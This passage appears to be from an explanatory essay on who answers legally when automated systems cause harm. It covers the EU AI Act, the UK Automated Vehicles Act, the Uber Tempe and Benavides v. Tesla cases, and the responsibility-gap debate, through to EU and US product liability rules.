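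Responsibility is hardest to divide when the original product is a general-purpose model. Suppose an ambulance service sets up a commercial chatbot to rank emergency calls. Under Article 25 the service becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and must account for the quality and documentation of a model it did not train and whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot's maker must normally co-operate by supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified, as it could in its terms of use, that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case the ambulance service would have a duty that fails the York group's test of achievability. Arguably this is the right result, because an organisation that cannot find out how a model works should not use it to decide who gets an ambulance first. On that view the rule protects patients, but only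 if the ambulance service knows that changing the chatbot's purpose has made it a provider.

Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as giving documentation to the companies that build on them. Anyone who retrains an existing model can become the provider of a new one, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this: the retraining must use more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Few will come close to that, although far less retraining can change how a model behaves. Responsibility for such a change therefore depends mainly on the rules for the finished system, which are much lighter if nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

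For other suppliers, the Act relies on contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act exempts suppliers that offer tools and components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose model. So the provider may have to answer for an open-source component whose authors are not obliged to explain it.

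### A named company for every self-driving vehicle

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the responsible party easier to identify. The Secretary of State, a government minister, can authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in the locations and circumstances listed in the authorisation. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle can therefore pass this test and still occasionally break the law, much as an AI system with a permitted error rate can still make errors.

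Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is named in a public register. The entity is normally a company and must be of good repute and good financial standing. The Secretary of State must set requirements that give the entity general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's agreement.

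The person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge* while the vehicle drives itself. Part 2 of the UK Act gives this person immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives, but they keep a driver's other duties. For example, they commit an offence if they switch on the self-driving feature when the vehicle is in an obviously dangerous state, and they remain liable for unpaid tolls. They lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the vehicle so that it drives itself somewhere the authorisation does not cover.

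If an authorised vehicle drives in a way that would have led to a person's prosecution for careless driving, the company faces regulatory action instead of prosecution for the driving offence. It can, however, commit separate offences by giving false safety information or withholding it. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, insurers will meet other road users' claims under a 2018 Act. The Secretary of State can also order a regulated company to provide redress if its breach of a requirement has caused road users harm, even if only "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

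Some vehicles will have nobody in a position to take control. A licensed operator must oversee their journeys and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. (The Act calls this company an "operator", but its role is closer to a deployer's.) Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

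This design leaves less room for argument about suppliers than the ship example did. The self-driving entity has to answer for the vehicle's driving whether the fault began in a camera, a map or a neural network, and can pursue its suppliers separately. The entity and the licensed operator could still dispute which of them is responsible. If a driverless car stops in a dangerous place and the operator is slow to respond, the entity can blame the slow response and the operator can blame the stop. One company may hold both roles, which removes that dispute but also an independent check on the vehicle.

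### How much of the UK Act is in force

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but its main provisions still need detailed regulations. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including vehicle authorisation. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contained only a draft. Because the immunity covers only people in authorised vehicles, nobody can rely on it yet.

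The draft sets the standard as a "careful and competent" human driver and describes it through behaviour that an assessor can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The department suggests that the same list could help the Secretary of State judge, after a collision, whether the vehicle had driven well enough. If so, a company could not easily argue that regulators were applying a different standard from the one its vehicle had met for authorisation.

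Some smaller parts of the Act already apply. Offences concerning vehicle tampering and unsuitable parts have covered software since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) adds that a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services began on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" to market a vehicle to UK users unless it is officially recognised as able to drive itself. This rule protects the division of duties as well as the buyer, since a driver who wrongly believes the car is responsible will not carry out the duties they still have.

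### Duties without the power to change the system

Both laws depend on people who supervise a system they did not design. Under the UK Act, an authorised vehicle may require the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The requirements must aim to ensure that this period is long enough for the person to prepare, that the vehicle drives safely in the meantime, and that it copes safely if nobody responds. The user-in-charge loses immunity when the period ends, even if they have not touched the controls. An exception applies if the offence results from the vehicle's failure to cope safely with the missed handover. A defendant who produces enough evidence to raise this exception can rely on it unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt.

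Whether the duty to take over can be met will depend mostly on how long that period is, which the government has not decided. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the Department for Transport is considering a minimum length. The draft safety principles do not cover the handover, which the department has left to other parts of the framework.

London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve opened to paying passengers on 3 September 2026, does not use the new division of duties. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. At that time, no operator in London had completed the first stage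 of the permit process for a driverless service. The government can grant those permits only with the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no company had yet launched a fully driverless passenger service anywhere in Europe.

Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, argues that a map of responsibilities should match "the technical reality of who can change what". For human oversight, he asks whether the overseer had the authority to change the outcome and could do so competently and reliably. He approves of the AI Act's requirement that overseers have competence, authority and support, but expects organisations to struggle to meet it because the main difficulties have hardly changed since the 1970s.

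A driver in one of the London cars can brake or steer, so a duty to intervene may be fair if the danger is visible in time. But Wayve, not the driver, can correct the software, retest it after an update and decide what evidence is sufficient to put it on the road. The driver still remains legally responsible for the journey, even when the cause of an accident lies in one of those tasks.

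## Why blame falls on the operator, and whether anyone else is left to answer

The drivers of London's robotaxis are responsible for their journeys but cannot correct the software, and many other operators are in a similar position. When an automated system causes harm, people tend to blame the operator. The operator was usually the last person who could have prevented the harm, so people naturally see their inaction as the cause. Operators are also easy to find. Police can learn within minutes who was in the driving seat, but investigators may need months to establish who chose the training data, which may have been the work of a whole department.

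Assurance can add a third reason, because it lets a developer count the operator as a safeguard. Ryan and colleagues describe how an assurance case can show that a system is acceptably safe through sound engineering, measures that make accidents less severe, and operational controls such as manual intervention. If the operator then fails to intervene, the assurance record already lists intervention as the operator's job. In one of their examples, an AI system watches for pedestrians and warns a safety driver, who is supposed to brake. If a late warning leads to late braking and a collision, the AI system has helped to cause the collision but cannot bear blame, so the driver may bear it instead.

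### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator who had limited control over an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, while people go on regarding the technology as sound. The operator protects the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, by absorbing the force of the crash. Ryan and colleagues use a related term, *liability sink*, for an operator who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. Elish focuses more on public perceptions of blame than on legal doctrine, but warns that those perceptions can influence official reports and legal decisions.

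One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

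French investigators concluded that the frozen sensors had started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses ultimately led to the crash. They also listed the system's feedback to the pilots and the pilots' training among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

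Elish thinks certification encourages people to blame the operator. Under the certification standard, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. The certificate covers the software but not its interaction with the pilot, which is where Flight 447 went wrong. Since the autopilot had met its standard, the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Elish cites official guidance for small aeroplanes, which is weak evidence of how regulators certified an Airbus. The reasoning still applies to any assurance process that examines a machine separately from the person who has to take over when it fails.

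Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Injured patients sued the manufacturer, and investigators traced the overdoses to a software error rather than to the technicians. Elish points out that inquiries had already assigned fault by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first one, and that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Unlike the automation on Flight 447, the machine had also failed to perform as designed. If that difference matters, operators of assured systems are at particular risk of being blamed, because a system that has passed assurance will often be performing as designed when it causes harm.

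### How well people supervise automation

Blaming an operator for not intervening is fairer if an attentive person would have done better. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 drivers on a test track. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

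Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. The researchers concluded that drivers need to understand that they must act, not just watch the road. Each driver faced only one staged hazard, and people may be more trusting on a test track than in traffic, so the 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers fail on public roads. But the result casts doubt on any assurance case that assumes an attentive driver will reliably intervene.

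Suppose a driving system mishandles one hazard in 1,000, and its developer assumes that drivers will catch 99% of these failures. The combined failure rate would be 0.001 × 0.01, or one hazard in 100,000. If drivers instead miss 28% of the failures, the combined rate is 0.001 × 0.28, or 28 in 100,000. Improving the software may not help as much as the multiplication suggests, because the software's failure rate and the drivers' miss rate are not independent. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware as automation increases, and that their skills decline when they stop using them.

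### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. Soon afterwards the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. The first official account of the software failures came two months after the crash.

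Ryan and colleagues compare the NTSB investigators' findings with the legal outcome. The car's software kept changing its classification of the woman, and each time it lost the information about her path, so it could not predict where she was going and warned the driver late. Uber's modifications had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. According to Elish, experts expected that Volvo's system would have stopped the car before it hit her.

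The investigators also criticised Uber's risk analysis, its monitoring of safety drivers and its safety culture. The company had underestimated *automation complacency*, people's tendency to pay less attention to a system they trust. A separate study that Ryan and colleagues draw on found that staff were under pressure to deliver, feared for the organisation's survival and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. State and federal regulators had provided too little oversight. The driver, who had been trained to take over in an emergency, was not paying attention to the road.

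In 2019 prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with the victim's family without admitting liability, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Four of the findings Ryan and colleagues list concern Uber's own conduct: its monitoring of drivers, its risk analysis, the disabled brakes and its safety culture. No court tested these findings. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity.

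The driver had a clear duty and neglected it, and Ryan and colleagues also consider her blameworthy, so the blame was not entirely misplaced. But she alone received a criminal penalty, and Uber's decisions had made her job harder. She had no timely warning, no automatic brakes to make up for a lapse, and too little supervision to correct her inattention. The car had not passed a demanding assurance process either, because a safety assessment was voluntary at the time, and Uber was relying on the driver to make up for the assurance it had not done.

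### A jury divides the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike a criminal court, which has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, a civil jury can divide the fault, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, near Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

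The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) summarizes the pretrial evidence. McGee, the driver, admitted that he had not been looking and that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs. He had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road by pressing the accelerator, and the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

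Other evidence pointed to Tesla. Its manual stated that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned it. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had these records but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Just before the crash the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but did not brake or sound a warning about them.

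Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. The judge, Beth Bloom, replied that his admission "does not necessarily lead to the conclusion that he alone is responsible". Under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much, so the question went to a jury.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled and was not part of the trial, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The jury in an earlier trial cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had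 been drinking. Marquette University Law School notes that *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported in July that the appeal was pending and that Florida, Alabama and Georgia had filed a brief supporting the company. Part of the dispute is over how to apply Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, it is about $128 million and the punitive award exceeds it. Judge Bloom based it on the full $129 million, which puts the limit at $387 million, well above the award.

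*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects to the whole verdict, arguing that the car met or exceeded every industry standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that making Tesla pay for omitting further safeguards will discourage companies from offering any. This is a serious objection to judging a 2019 car by later technology, such as a camera that watches the driver. I think it is weaker when applied to the limits on where Autopilot could operate, because Tesla had stated those limits itself and left drivers to enforce them.

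The verdict counts against the strongest version of the liability sink argument. The jury assigned the operator the larger share of the fault, but it also examined how the manufacturer had designed the system he was supervising. Plaintiffs, unlike prosecutors, have a financial reason to bring evidence about the design to court, since a company can usually pay more than a driver can.

### Why "users can check" failed as a defence

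Companies sometimes leave it to the public to catch errors. In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries and generally know not to trust AI output blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the court rejected this argument because it regarded the summaries as Google's own, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that view, Google is liable for the summaries just as a newspaper is liable for a false story, even if readers could have looked up the facts.

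Schneier also estimates how many errors users would have to catch. Tests in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so he calculates that it produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower, though still very large. The ruling may not survive further challenge, and it concerns published statements, not physical injuries. A court could more easily accept that a trained driver has a duty to check than that a search engine user does.

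Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but lost the case.

### The responsibility gap

In each of these cases somebody with the power to act differently had arguably done something wrong. Some philosophers think AI will also cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias made the argument about machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). A general version runs as follows:

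1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who built, deployed or operated the learning system had enough control over the harmful output, or could have foreseen it.
3. The system is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.

The argument is most convincing when everyone involved has been careful. A developer that skipped its tests can be blamed, but if the developer tested thoroughly, the deployer respected the operating domain and the operator had no time to react, there may be nobody to blame, even though human decisions caused the injury. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

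In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the second premise. He argues that commanders can have control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that superiors in general can be responsible because they are in command. A company that deploys an AI system has similar control. It cannot foresee which scans a stroke-detection tool will misread, but if it accepted an error rate of 1%, it knew that the tool would misread some. This seems enough to make the harm attributable to the company. But the company may not deserve blame, because accepting that error rate may have been the best choice available.

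Another reply is that institutions can be responsible even when it is hard to single out a person. Porter and colleagues point out that the law already treats institutions as persons, and that most philosophers regard them as moral agents. This answers much of the worry about compensation, since a company can pay even if no one can identify the engineer who made the mistake. It helps less with blame. Porter and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. If none of the members did anything wrong, it is unclear where the institution's guilt would come from.

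Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that technology creates a gap at all, because holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of system. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci reject both this optimism and Matthias's pessimism in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They distinguish four problems:

- a gap in *culpability*, when nobody deserves blame
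- a gap in *moral accountability*, when the people involved cannot explain what happened to those affected
- a gap in *public accountability*, when citizens cannot get an explanation from public institutions
- a gap in *active responsibility*, when people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm

Their distinction makes the dispute easier to settle. Himmelreich's reply shows that someone can usually be asked to explain the decision to use a system. The gap in culpability can remain, and that may sometimes be acceptable. Ryan and colleagues cite the philosopher Munch, who sees an advantage in this gap because it spares individuals unfair blame. They reject this as a reason to leave responsibilities unclear, because to prevent the next accident, investigators need to know who did what.

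### Whether passing assurance widens the gap

A passed assurance process can widen the gap in culpability. Ryan and colleagues observe that people may think it unfair to hold a developer responsible for residual risk if it exercised due diligence. The deployer can argue that it relied on a sound assurance case, and the assessor can argue that the record was in order. The operator has no equivalent defence if the assurance case gave them the job of catching whatever the others missed. Good paperwork from everyone else can therefore make the operator look like the only person who failed.

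The same process can narrow gaps in accountability by recording who decided what. Ryan and colleagues had to treat Uber as a single actor because the public documents did not name who made its decisions. A good assurance record would have shown who agreed to disable Volvo's brakes and what evidence they had that a safety driver could compensate.

The record's protection for operators depends on what it must contain. If an assurance case only says that the driver will intervene, investigators have a reason to blame the driver. If it must also include evidence that ordinary drivers can notice a failure and respond in time after half an hour of uneventful supervision, an assessor can reject a weak safeguard before anyone relies on it. Elish similarly suggests that certification should consider how people and machines interact.

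The record also has to be available to people outside the company. The plaintiffs used the log of McGee's 23 strikeouts to help show that Tesla knew how he was using Autopilot. Tesla told them that it had no further crash data, but an outside researcher retrieved some. Electrek reports that the judge penalised the company for this in October 2025 and called its conduct "willful".

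## What an assurance record proves in a claim for damages

Tesla's log of George McGee's inattention helped the people who were suing Tesla. An assurance record can hurt a developer in the same way, although the developer will often be the first to bring it to court, to show that it did everything the standard required. How much this helps the developer depends on what the injured person has to prove. A record of careful work is a fairly direct answer to a negligence claim, which concerns the developer's conduct. It answers a product liability claim less directly, because that claim concerns the product, which may be defective however carefully the developer made it.

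### Evidence of care in a negligence claim

American courts have long refused to let an industry decide what counts as reasonable care. The leading case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. The defendants argued that they had followed normal practice, since most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

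A jury can treat an AI developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of reasonable care and still find that a reasonable developer would have done more, especially as the certificate covers the company's management and not the product that caused the injury. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarise US case law, takes the same view of compliance with statutes. But in most states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is itself negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that type of accident.

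In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. If P is the probability of an accident, L is the loss it would cause and B is the burden of preventing it, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, but an assurance record often contains some of them. Test results show how often the system failed, which helps to estimate P, and an engineer may have written down what a fix would cost. The record therefore hurts a developer that rejected a cheap precaution against a likely risk, but helps if the precaution was expensive and the risk remote.

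### Compliance and defect in US product liability

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Missing or inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. Section 4 covers the effect of safety statutes and regulations on both kinds of claim:

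- If the product violates an applicable rule, it is defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce.
- If the product complies, the court should take this into account, but can still find the product defective.

The two halves differ because most safety rules set a minimum, and a legislature that bans products below it has not decided that all others are safe. Rules also become outdated, and regulators often depend on manufacturers for information. The commentary to section 4 does allow a judge to rule that a compliant product is not defective if the rule is recent, addresses the exact design or warning in dispute, and came from a thorough and expert process. This exception will seldom help AI developers as long as most AI rules call for risk management without specifying how a particular system must behave.

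Section 4 applies only to statutes and regulations. Courts generally treat a voluntary standard as evidence of industry practice. The Chamber of Commerce relies on such evidence in *Benavides* when it argues that Tesla's car met every industry standard of 2019. Even if those standards had been law, that argument would not have settled the case under section 4.

A Restatement has legal force only where courts adopt it, and some states have statutes that favour manufacturers more. In Texas, a manufacturer that complied with a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk is presumed not liable. The claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. American courts also disagree about whether stand-alone software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that product liability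 claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app could go ahead.

### When federal approval blocks a claim: Lohr and Riegel

Federal approval can stop a claim before a jury hears it. A 1976 statute on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and a duty that a state court enforces through damages can count as such a requirement. In two cases against Medtronic, the US Supreme Court considered how far this protects a manufacturer and reached opposite results.

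In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device under the 510(k) procedure, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The court allowed Lohr's claims to proceed. The FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older device but had not decided whether its design was safe. A 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for the FDA's full *premarket approval*.

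*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. The catheter had premarket approval, which the FDA grants only after weighing a device's benefits against its risks and finding reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The manufacturer then needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety. The Supreme Court voted eight to one to block Riegel's claims, including those for negligence and strict liability. A jury that found the catheter's design unsafe would have contradicted the FDA's decision about that design. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not believe Congress had intended to take away so many patients' right to sue.

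Most AI-enabled medical devices on the US market were cleared through 510(k), so *Lohr* is the more relevant precedent for their developers. A court may not even admit the clearance as evidence. In *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep a surgical mesh's 510(k) clearance from the jury because it was weak evidence of safety and could mislead jurors. But a judge in Arizona admitted 510(k) evidence in trials over Bard's blood-clot filters.

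These cases depended on the wording of a statute about medical devices, and most other AI products have no comparable federal approval. Some military suppliers have a separate defence, and legislators have proposed new liability protections for AI developers.

### Defective software under the EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The definition of a product now expressly includes software, but the directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for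 professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, any reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, and the relevant safety requirements. A passed assessment is therefore relevant, but the directive does not make it sufficient proof that the product was not defective.

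Claimants will often need the developer's records. Once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it consists of thousands of pages of test logs.

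The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions make this easier. The court presumes that the product is defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk in question
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

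If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Two defences are especially relevant to developers that have passed assurance. The first protects a developer from liability if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. It applies only if the law required the thing that made the product unsafe. Following a voluntary standard does not qualify, and neither does meeting a legal minimum that left the developer free to build something safer.

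The other defence applies if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. If the developer still controls the product after sale, for instance through updates, it must also take account of knowledge that emerges while it has that control. It also cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after sale if the defect was caused by an update under its control or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer therefore could not use that argument after an update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

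### Which countries are ready

Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, only three of the 27 had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
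| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The German Bundestag has since passed the new product liability law, according to an October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law will cover apps, other software and AI from 9 December, Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Sweden will probably be late, as the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed starting date. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

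A patient injured in a country that misses the deadline cannot normally enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

The directive generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules, but some differences will remain. It lets member states exclude the state-of-the-art defence. Finland does so, and Hungary limits the defence for medicines. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to obtain a presumption. The directive does not expressly permit that variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

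### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation, but the conformity assessments that providers of high-risk systems must complete before release will produce much of the evidence in these cases. The European Commission's *Article 43* contains the rules as the EU adopted them in 2024, with a different procedure for each of three groups of systems:

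- **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition. The provider can assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise it must use a *notified body*, an outside assessor designated by a member state.
- **Other stand-alone high-risk systems**, including those that rank emergency calls or job applicants. The provider assesses itself, with no notified body involved.
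- **Products already subject to certain EU safety laws**, such as medical devices. The provider follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves a notified body, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps for self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for compliance. In a claim for damages, this declaration is only the defendant's statement about its own product, so its value depends on the supporting documents. A notified body's certificate at least provides an outside opinion, though a court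 would still want to know what the body examined.

Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, give the provider a further advantage. Once the Official Journal lists a standard, regulators must presume that a system conforming to it meets the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. This presumption of compliance makes it harder for a claimant to prove that the system breached a mandatory requirement, which would lead a court to presume a defect. The claimant can still show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

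The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives businesses more time to understand standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished.

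The new liability rules will take effect almost a year before the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems and nearly 20 months before its duties for medical devices. Until those duties apply, claimants cannot base a presumption of defect on a breach of them, and developers cannot use the Act's assessments in their defence. Both sides will have to rely on other safety laws, voluntary standards and general arguments about the level of safety that people can expect.

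### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive does not help a patient who wants to sue a hospital for using an AI tool carelessly, unless the hospital also counts as the tool's manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, claimants would have needed less evidence, judges could have asked AI providers to hand over what they held, and in certain circumstances courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the harm. Under that presumption, a patient who had proved that a hospital was careless might not have had to prove separately how the carelessness affected the AI's output.

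The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 6 October. In December the European Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

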